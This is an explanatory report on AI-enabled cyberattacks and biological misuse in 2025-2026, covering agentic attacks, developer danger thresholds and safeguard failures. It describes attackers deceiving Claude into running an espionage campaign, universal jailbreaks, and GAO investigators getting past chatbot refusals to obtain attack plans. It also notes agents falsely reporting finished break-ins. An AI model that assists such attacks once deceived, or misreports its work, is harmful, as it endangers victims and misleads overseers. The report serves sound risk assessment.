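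Agents could make the computer work much easier. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, is mainly concerned with agents that use or create tools for designing or optimising biological systems, and less with tools that only classify or interpret data. SecureBio's tests, in which an agent rebuilt published biological tools, suggest that this concern is realistic. An agent could perhaps have written the missing gene-finding program for King and colleagues. But the LabBench results showed that agents are still poor at choosing which experiment to do next, and design work involves many such choices.

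Automated laboratories, where machines carry out experiments, could take over part of the physical work. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to one. Over six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients for producing a standard test protein. According to Hindustan Times, the cost of the ingredients fell by about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram of protein.

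The model could use each round of results to improve its next proposals. Such testing would also help with unreliable predictors, because a laboratory that can test thousands of candidates can tolerate many wrong ones. But the product in this task was harmless, machines could easily measure the result, and people still had to keep the laboratory running.

An attacker would also need access to such a laboratory. Few people could build one in secret, and a company that rents one out can check its customers and the work they request, as DNA suppliers do. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on safeguards for automated laboratories and for companies that do experiments under contract. It also wants better ways to report signs of misuse to the police, because a customer one company rejects may try another.

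## Misuse found in the real world

Records of misuse show what some people have tried to do with AI outside trials and laboratory experiments. The records are now extensive for cyberattacks. During 2026 criminals and spies began to hand whole stages of break-ins to AI agents. Biology has only a few published cases, and they involve working scientists whose purposes are unclear.

### How misuse comes to light

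AI companies find a lot of misuse in their own usage records. They can sometimes see an attacker preparing an operation, but they can't see what happens on other systems or how attackers use open-weight models on their own computers. Attackers also steal access to other people's AI accounts, so their activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, dealt with several such thefts in 2026, and the worst cost the victim $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

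Incident responders see the damage after a break-in, but often have to infer from leftover code or very fast activity that the attacker used AI. Researchers sometimes find an attacker's server exposed on the internet, with tools, notes and stolen data on it. These servers provide unusually direct evidence, though mostly about careless attackers.

Amazon runs decoy systems that record what attackers do to them. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that these decoys recorded attacks by AI agents in October and early November 2026. The agents also reported successes on other systems, but Amazon could not verify those reports. An agent's report of a break-in is weak evidence, because models sometimes report finishing tasks that they have not finished.

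Government alerts draw on a wider range of victims but usually leave out the details. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned on 30 November 2026 of numerous incidents involving AI agents. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA did not say how many incidents there were or which federal agencies the attackers had hit.

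The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the losses, so the figures mostly reflect fraud rather than computer break-ins. The FBI thinks the figures may be too low, and they probably are, since victims can rarely tell whether AI wrote a message.

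Most of these sources have something to gain from what they publish. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reproduces the social media post in which Google announced its main finding of November 2026 and also promoted its own AI security product. AI companies also have little reason to publicise misuse they failed to stop. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case described in its latest report.

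### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a cyberattack campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's model, Claude, to attack about 30 targets around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the attacks succeeded. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the attackers deceived Claude about their purpose and that it then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently.

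The percentage comes from Anthropic alone and depends on what it counted. Suppose an operation has 100 tasks, and a person does only the ten that decide whom to attack and what to steal. AI has then done 90% of the tasks but made none of the most important decisions. Summaries of the claim also differ. An entry in OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) applies the figure only to "tactical hacking tasks", which is narrower than the whole operation. The entry classifies the campaign as a confirmed AI incident, but it relies on articles about Anthropic's announcement and so adds no independent confirmation.

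Anthropic had mixed incentives, because a dramatic case supports its warnings about AI, but reporting it meant admitting that its own product had done the hacking. The central claim, that an agent can carry out most of the steps in a real attack, has since become easier to believe because Google and American agencies have reported similar operations using other companies' models.

### What the banned accounts were doing

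The espionage campaign was far from typical. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared the activity of each of 832 accounts with a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Anthropic had banned these accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About two-thirds wanted help writing malicious software, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move through a network after getting in. This supports the view that AI mainly acted as an assistant during that period. In the second half of the year, however, requests began to shift from standalone malicious software to work inside a victim's network.

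Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

That rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. An account can also score highly without a known victim, because the score measures how concerning the activity was, not whether an attack worked.

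The espionage group, the most serious case in the study, scored the maximum of 100. Counting methods alone would not have singled it out, because dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as wide a range. It stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one step after another and decide what to do next.

### Agents take over whole stages

This kind of automation spread quickly, according to Google's regular reports. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described the first malicious programs that called AI models while running, and judged the approach "still nascent". In February 2026, Google wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building agents. By May, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move towards "industrial-scale" use of AI. In June, written testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026)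 called the shift from typed prompts to agents the most critical structural change of the past year.

As of September, Google had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In one case from the spring that came close, a suspected criminal used AI to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials in less than six hours.

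Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack instead of only giving advice.

| Attacker, as Anthropic describes them | Reported scale | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Much of the work from preparation to data theft, while a person chose the targets |
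| Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters | In one operation, data from about 200 customers of a software company | Nearly all of the work in that operation |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched for unknown software flaws and collected information while its operators were away |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 breached | Helped at every stage, including building a search engine for stolen personal data |
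| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Tested websites for weaknesses and exploited them without supervision |

The last of these attackers tried and failed to access an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such operations are. People still selected the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step.

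None of these attackers used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so they got their results with weaker systems than the ones that took over whole simulated networks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

In November 2026 Google reported that it had, for the first time, seen attackers use a system that found and exploited software flaws "without a human in the loop". Its analysts found the system on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims. Help Net Security describes it as a set of AI agents that studied newly released patches, wrote attacks on the flaws they fixed and launched them. This threatens any organisation that is slow to install patches, and slow patching was already a common weakness.

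The phrase "without a human in the loop" applies only to finding and exploiting a flaw. A person had still built the system and connected it to AI models, and the apparent interest in French media, entertainment and education sites suggests that someone had chosen what to target. A note on the server described the system as a pilot. The server also held more ordinary hacking tools, so the stolen data does not show how many victims the agents had breached by themselves.

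### The FBI alert and the attacks on American agencies

Three days before Google's report, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, freely available software that uses AI agents to look for weaknesses in networks. Its developer presented it as a tool for security testing. The FBI found that attackers had used it since at least August 2026 against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

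Press accounts disagree about another figure in the alert, from an attack on customers of a cloud backup service. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the attack gave access to more than 2,250 customer systems. IBTimes UK and The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) both describe attempted sign-ins. IBTimes UK adds that these were not 2,250 confirmed breaches, so it is safer to treat the figure as a count of attempts.

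ARTEX connects to other developers' AI models and has none of its own. The Vanguard USA quotes the FBI's finding that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, which were cheap and had few visible safeguards. American AI companies would therefore see little of this activity in their records. The developer withdrew the original software in October, but copies continued to circulate, as they would if an open-weight model were withdrawn.

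CISA said in an alert at the end of November that AI tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but do not change their methods or the weaknesses they target. Google and the NCSC have reached similar conclusions.

Other cases may be more serious. LB.ua's *ФБР попередило що хакери використовують штучний інтелект для автоматизації атак у США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a second FBI warning in December about attacks on government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Officials increasingly suspect that hackers linked to China used ARTEX to break into several government systems, including an unclassified one at the CIA. American agencies have not confirmed this, and IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* reports that the attackers' identity and exact method remain unclear.

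### What the public record counts

*AI Hacking Incidents*, an online record of published cases, listed 289 cyberattacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or credible evidence suggests that they did. It grades 146 as confirmed, meaning that a victim, a government, an AI company or the main investigator has said, with evidence, that the attackers used AI. The evidence for another 110 is strong but indirect, and 33 are only suspected.

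| Year | Cases | AI did attack work itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

Across all years, AI ran 25 of the attacks on its own, ran 67 with some human direction, and assisted a person in the other 197.

The site's compilers warn that they are counting published reports and will have made mistakes. Only 57 of the 289 cases come from two or more independent publishers. The cases also vary widely in how much harm they involve. Several early ones are single attempts at fraud with a faked voice, whereas The Vanguard USA reports that the security company CrowdStrike claims one Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

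Changes in reporting could produce the same pattern without any change in attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks involving AI every year, and AI does the work in 200 of them. If publishers write up 8% of all attacks, the record will contain 80 cases, 16 of them with AI doing the work. Now suppose AI-run attacks become big news, so the next year publishers write up 40% of those and 12% of the rest. The record will contain 176 cases, 80 of them with AI doing the work, although both kinds of attack are as common as before.

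Those invented figures come close to the real ones, but they depend on publishers having become five times as likely to report an AI-run attack. Some increase is plausible, partly because today's agents are fast but noisy and therefore easier to detect, but a fivefold increase seems too large for reporting to be the whole explanation. Google's change of view between September and November and the incidents CISA has handled are also evidence of a real rise.

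Other counts have similar problems. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* tracks media coverage automatically, so it partly measures journalists' interest. Google found that disclosures of software flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026, but some of that rise may come from defenders, who also use AI to find flaws. Many supposed exploits also do not work. After patches for two flaws came out in October, hundreds of useless exploits appeared online.

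John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, suggests assuming that every attacker now uses AI in some way, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If he is right, counting attacks that involve AI will soon be of little use, and the useful measure will be how much of each attack AI carries out. Break-ins by AI companies' own agents during testing should be counted separately, because nobody intended harm. AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* lists one such break-in for July 2026.

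The usual expert view in 2025 was that AI gave attackers incremental help with familiar tasks. Attackers still use familiar methods, but AI now does more of the work. The NCSC had expected only the most capable states to use AI fully in advanced operations. By the summer of 2026, criminal groups and one political activist were using AI agents at most stages of an attack. Their operations may not have been "advanced" in the NCSC's sense, but this automation spread beyond states sooner than many people expected.

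### Biological cases

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases of biological research. The company believes it is the first to publish evidence that its products may have been used to develop biological weapons. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries involved.

- In the first case, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.
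- In the second, a researcher with a credible institutional affiliation spent several weeks discussing how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Safeguards confined the researcher to Anthropic's weaker models, and the company judged that their help was limited and mostly clerical.
- In the third, Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour for a laboratory associated with a state. It concerned how a family of viruses evades the immune system, and the stated experiment would have weakened the virus.
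- In the fourth, a researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to catalogue components of animal venoms and optimise them by computer. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but similar compounds can paralyse people.
- In the fifth, a researcher in a national programme redesigned toxins by computer and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

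Anthropic writes of the scientists that it does "not assert that they intended harm", and that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical, dual-use work. The scientists themselves may not know the purpose of their work. Most of the thousands of people who worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

The users' secrecy is also ambiguous. All five worked in places where Anthropic does not offer its services or reached Claude through disguised accounts, but a scientist with peaceful aims in one of those places would also have to disguise their account. The vague progress reports are more suspicious, though governments and companies keep ordinary research secret too. The planned use of a military institute is a better reason for concern, because it is evidence of who might use the results.

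It is also hard to tell how much AI contributed. Using AI to write a grant application in an hour saves a scientist time, but the scientist still has to do the laboratory work. In the first case, Claude later helped edit research documents, and Anthropic infers that the project had gone beyond a proposal. That shows the research was continuing, but it does not show that Claude made it possible.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in what it calls adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science. Anthropic uses the five cases to argue that companies should offer advanced biological capabilities only to users they have checked. It does not present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. Checking users would also suit Anthropic's policy of refusing service in certain countries, but the difficulty of judging intent is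 still a good reason to do it.

### Chemical cases and completed weapons

Anthropic's report has sections on biological misuse and conventional weapons, but none on chemical weapons. The two toxin cases are the most similar, since toxins, like chemical agents, do not spread from person to person. The lack of a chemical section does not show how often people seek help with chemical weapons. Hersman and Nelson complain that the field neglects chemical weapons, and this seems true of published accounts of misuse as well as of tests.

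None of these accounts attributes a completed biological or chemical weapon to help from AI. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for cyberattacks, because biological and chemical attacks were already rare before AI. A few years without one would be unsurprising even if AI had made them considerably easier. Governments may also know of attempts they have not disclosed.

### Beginners or faster experts

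The FBI says ARTEX allows people with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against several targets at once. Anthropic goes further and claims that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Both describe what the tools make possible, but neither compares what the same people achieved with and without AI, as a controlled trial would.

The people in Anthropic's cases do not look like complete beginners. The two undergraduates were studying computer engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The Russian group matches public descriptions of an established state operation. The activist attacked websites through a previously undocumented flaw, which would once have suggested considerable skill, but Claude helped develop the attack. Investigators can no longer reliably judge attackers' skill from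 the quality of their tools, so Anthropic's claim is harder to confirm or refute.

Guru and colleagues provide better evidence about skill. Among the 832 banned accounts, the correlation between technical skill and the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the differences in risk. They also saw more low- and medium-skilled users asking for help during live break-ins. Less skilled people are therefore attempting more serious attacks, but the study does not establish how often they succeed. *AI Hacking Incidents* includes a confirmed case from 2025 of a novice who built malicious software with AI, and two cases involving teenagers from the same year that it grades as suspected.

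The evidence that AI makes capable attackers faster is stronger, because investigators can reconstruct when each step of a break-in happened. The FBI, Google and Anthropic have each described operations that took only a few hours, though they rarely say how long comparable attacks took before. The biological cases also involve trained people. They cannot show whether novices are seeking similar help, because Anthropic selected the five examples and its safeguards are designed to block the requests novices would be most likely to make.

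AI can do a lot of additional harm by making skilled hackers faster, even if it creates no new attackers. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), points out that skilled hackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only crude automated scans. AI agents make it practical to closely examine even a small organisation's forgotten websites and old software. Organisations that skilled attackers once overlooked can no longer rely on obscurity for protection.

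## Expert forecasts and the developers' own danger thresholds

Large biological attacks are too rare for their number to show how much AI has changed the risk. Suppose the chance of a major human-caused epidemic is either 0.3% or 1.5% a year. The chance of ten years without one is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher, so ten quiet years would barely help anyone tell which rate was right. But if such an epidemic kills 100,000 people, the average is 300 deaths a year at the lower rate and 1,500 at the higher.

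Governments and companies have to judge the risk before there are attacks to measure it by. Researchers collect experts' judgements as forecasts. AI developers make their own when they decide whether a new model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In structured forecasting, researchers ask people to estimate the probability that a precisely defined event will happen by a fixed date, so that anyone can later check whether it did. Participants often see one another's forecasts and can then revise their own. Researchers usually report the median, or middle, forecast, because a few extreme answers barely affect it. Many studies include both specialists and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects.

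The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the largest forecasting study of AI and biological weapons when it came out. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change in various scenarios.

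| Scenario | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but they are demanding. Developers would have to keep the weights of leading models closed and protect the models against jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals). Major economies would also have to make DNA suppliers check every customer and order, and the new American rules require much less than that.

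Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey.

Taken literally, this means the experts should have raised their forecast to 1.5% before the study was published. But when FRI put a similar question to 77 people later in 2025, the median forecast was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups were different, and some people in the second may not have known about o3's score. Experts may also have imagined that an AI able to beat virologists would be far more capable than o3 in other ways.

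The forecasts in the table aren't very consistent with each other either. The median risk is slightly lower if half of all non-experts can make live influenza than it is for a high test score, even though the first is a much more direct danger. The 1.5% shows that experts thought such a model would be dangerous, but it is a poor estimate of today's risk.

A median can also hide wide disagreement. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasts were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, which is 200 times as high. The choice of forecasters matters too. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did, except for natural pathogens.

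### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

Nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2028, but respondents to the later survey also predicted the results of the Active Site trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the median predictions with the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

| | Without AI | With AI |
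|---|---|---|
| Prediction of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Prediction of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Prediction of all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were the furthest from the results, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it, so the virologists' main mistake seems to have been overestimating novices rather than AI. The comparison is rough because there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

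After learning the results, 65 of the 77 people made a second forecast of the risk of a major outbreak. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasts also moved closer together, but participants had by then seen each other's answers, and the convergence doesn't show that the forecasts became more accurate.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. The forecasters thus expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to roughly double the risk, which makes sense if an attacker still faces other barriers.

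They did not expect such a gain soon. Their median forecast for success with AI was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, since forecasters in the 2025 study predicted the virology test result about five years too late, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models' laboratory advice had improved considerably by 2026. So far, forecasters have underestimated how fast models would improve on tests and overestimated how many novices using them would succeed in the laboratory.

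### The international assessment

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 gives its conclusions in words instead of probabilities. Bengio and colleagues are most confident about cyberattacks. They conclude that models can find software vulnerabilities and write malicious code, and that criminals and state-linked attackers already use such models. They leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

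They are confident that models can provide detailed technical information about biological and chemical weapons, including expert-level laboratory instructions. They are much less sure how much this increases the risk, because it is hard to tell how much material barriers still hinder attackers. They also note that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after failing to rule out that the models could help novices make such weapons.

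The cyber conclusions have become outdated faster than the biological ones. They came before models took over AISI's simulated networks and before Google found attackers using AI agents to exploit flaws without human help. No comparable new evidence has emerged about biological attacks.

### How a developer sets a threshold

A developer first decides which attacker and what kind of harm it is worried about, then describes the ability a model would need to make that harm much more likely. It then chooses harmless tasks to stand in for that ability and, for each task, sets a score below which it would conclude that the model lacks the ability.

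Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes a test in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times the internet-only score. The Opus 4 group reached 2.53 times that score, and everyone in it still made critical errors. Anthropic nevertheless applied its stricter protections to Opus 4 because, given the evidence as a whole, it could no longer rule out the need for them. It kept its basic protections for Sonnet 4.

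Anthropic now applies the stricter protections to any model that does at least as well as Opus 4 on automated tests. It reserves the expensive trials for weaker models that might not need those protections. Automated tests can rarely show that a leading model is safe, because models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, as a researcher on the Active Site trial wrote for METR.

Anthropic's thresholds also cover chemical weapons, but the company prioritizes biological agents that could cause a pandemic, because a chemical catastrophe would probably require many smaller attacks. The tests it listed in February were almost entirely biological, as Hersman and Nelson would have predicted.

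### The levels compared

Anthropic calls its two levels CB-1 and CB-2, and OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. OpenAI's definitions below come from the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out its thresholds.

| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | CB-2: the model can take the place of world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish |
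| OpenAI | High: the model gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help to create a known threat | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can itself complete the work on a biological threat without people |

CB-1 and High are very similar. CB-2 and Critical differ more, because CB-2 requires a model to replace specialists, while a model could be Critical under OpenAI's definition if it only helps an expert create something new. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

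OpenAI applies the same two levels to cyberattacks. A model is High if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. Anthropic tests its models' cyber abilities but leaves cyberattacks out of the core threats in its risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough.

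Google DeepMind calls its equivalent thresholds *critical capability levels*. It also sets a lower "alert threshold" for each, so it can respond before a model reaches the critical level. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction.

### The latest decisions

In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In September it made the same judgement about Claude Opus 5.5, and also judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2.

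In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model. Fable, the widely available version, blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This suggests Anthropic still treats its newest models as at least CB-1.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and on 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model in that category.

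### What "cannot rule out" means

A developer that "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability no longer has evidence that the model is safe, but it may not have evidence that the model is dangerous. In February Anthropic wrote that its models with stronger protections "potentially do meet" the threshold for known weapons. It said it was uncertain because nobody knows how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and the tests only approximate the real task.

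Adding safeguards can be sensible even if a model is probably harmless. Suppose unnecessary safeguards do 1 unit of harm, and releasing a dangerous model without them does 100. The safeguards are then worth adding if the model has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. A developer may also take precautions before a model exists. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay precautionary and said no incident had prompted it.

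Anthropic's wording has become firmer since February. In its October filing to sell shares to the public, it stated that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully assist people seeking such weapons, according to *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A company selling shares has a legal incentive to disclose every serious risk, so the filing is weak evidence that Anthropic had learned something new. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is better because AISI later watched it take over a hardened network in every completed run. No outsider has published a similarly direct test of whether a model can help a novice make a weapon.

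A threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk rating also takes safeguards into account. Anthropic could therefore say in February that its models might have crossed the threshold for known weapons and still rate the risk as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

### Developers as their own judges

The developer writes the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and can change the definition. In February, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covered any model that could significantly help a team with expert support develop a weapon far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In May, Anthropic changed the definition to a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic called the change a clarification, but Mowshowitz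 objects that the new definition leaves out other ways a model might help.

His objection has merit, because a model that makes a team of experts much faster without replacing any of them might meet the old definition but not the new one. Experts who tested Claude Opus 4.6 for the February report found it useful in this way, though they did not think it consistently produced new ideas. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed it below CB-2, and admitted that the decision was much less clear than for earlier models. The old definition also required extreme damage, so Mythos 5 might not have met it either.

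The CB-2 decision depends heavily on a few people's judgement. In February, Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on a test of creative biology, compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates. The evidence against CB-2 came from a trial in which experts used the model to write a procedure for reconstructing a virus. Their procedures averaged 5.6 critical errors, and Anthropic had decided in advance that 1.8 or more would rule the ability out. Only three experts assessed how much Mythos 5.1 could help with chemical weapons.

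Anthropic also has reasons not to find that a model has reached CB-2. It wrote in February that blocking every use relevant to novel weapons could seriously hold back beneficial research, and blocking those uses would presumably lose it customers too. But it does publish findings that reflect badly on it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's August report raised its rating of the risk from known weapons to "low" after the company discovered an eleven-month gap in its safeguards.

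Outsiders do some checking, but the developer still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the part on automated AI research in Anthropic's February report. AISI, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release.

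## How well safeguards and restricted access hold

A developer that thinks a new model may be dangerous usually releases it anyway, relying on several layers of safeguards that stop different kinds of misuse.

### What each layer can catch

The first layer, the refusals trained into the model, works best against people who say openly what they want and is much weaker against someone persistent. Anthropic wrote in its February risk report that many widely known *universal jailbreaks* can get past the refusals of most AI models. A jailbreak is universal if it works on nearly any question in a field, so an attacker who has one can keep asking for help.

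Classifiers, the second layer, can block answers to disguised requests that the model fails to refuse, but only on subjects the developer has chosen. In February, Anthropic's strongest classifiers targeted known chemical and biological weapons, but not everything that might help with a novel weapon. Cyberattacks are particularly hard to screen for, because a request to test your own network looks much like a request to attack someone else's.

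Monitoring accounts can reveal a harmful project even when each request looks innocent. This works well against cyberattacks, which generate a lot of activity, and Anthropic's 832 banned accounts show that companies can find attackers. It works less well against someone who gets one useful answer and leaves. For biological misuse, Anthropic has given less priority to reviewing conversations afterwards because the reviews rarely produced anything it could act on.

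Identity checks and limited release keep out people with no good reason to use a model's most dangerous abilities, but they don't stop an approved user with bad intentions or someone who has stolen an approved user's login.

How well these layers work together depends on how much help an attacker needs. Anthropic expects a novice making a biological weapon to need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. If safeguards let through 1% of harmful questions at random, someone who asked 50 would most likely get no answers, but with a universal jailbreak they might get all 50. Anthropic admits that someone might instead get a complete plan in a single session, and it is less confident that its safeguards would prevent this.

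Anthropic pays outsiders up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak they find, and more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025. By February 2026 they and other testers had found some, though most seemed to make the model's answers worse. Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped. It knew of none that the public could easily find, but criminals who found one would have little reason to report it. Later in 2026 Anthropic also discovered the eleven-month gap in its safeguards, which shows that a layer can fail for months unnoticed.

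### The government's covert test

On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published the results of a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators had run the test that spring without telling the companies. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to one about a physical attack on the electricity grid.

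All four chatbots refused some requests at first. The investigators got past the refusals and obtained a plan from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. After consulting experts and visiting sites, GAO judged the plans "largely viable". They also contained errors, including inaccurate maps, and GAO did not test every instruction.

Neither scenario involved hacking or chemical or biological weapons, so the test provides evidence about safeguards but not about the chatbots' abilities in those fields. It may also provide little evidence about the strongest safeguards, since Anthropic, at least, had designed its strictest classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

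The test does show that a high refusal rate can be misleading. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), one company told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals and a third a less harmful alternative. The investigators still obtained what they sought. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' biology study also reported little difficulty with safeguards.

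Monitoring did not stop the investigators either. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake.

The companies disputed parts of the report:

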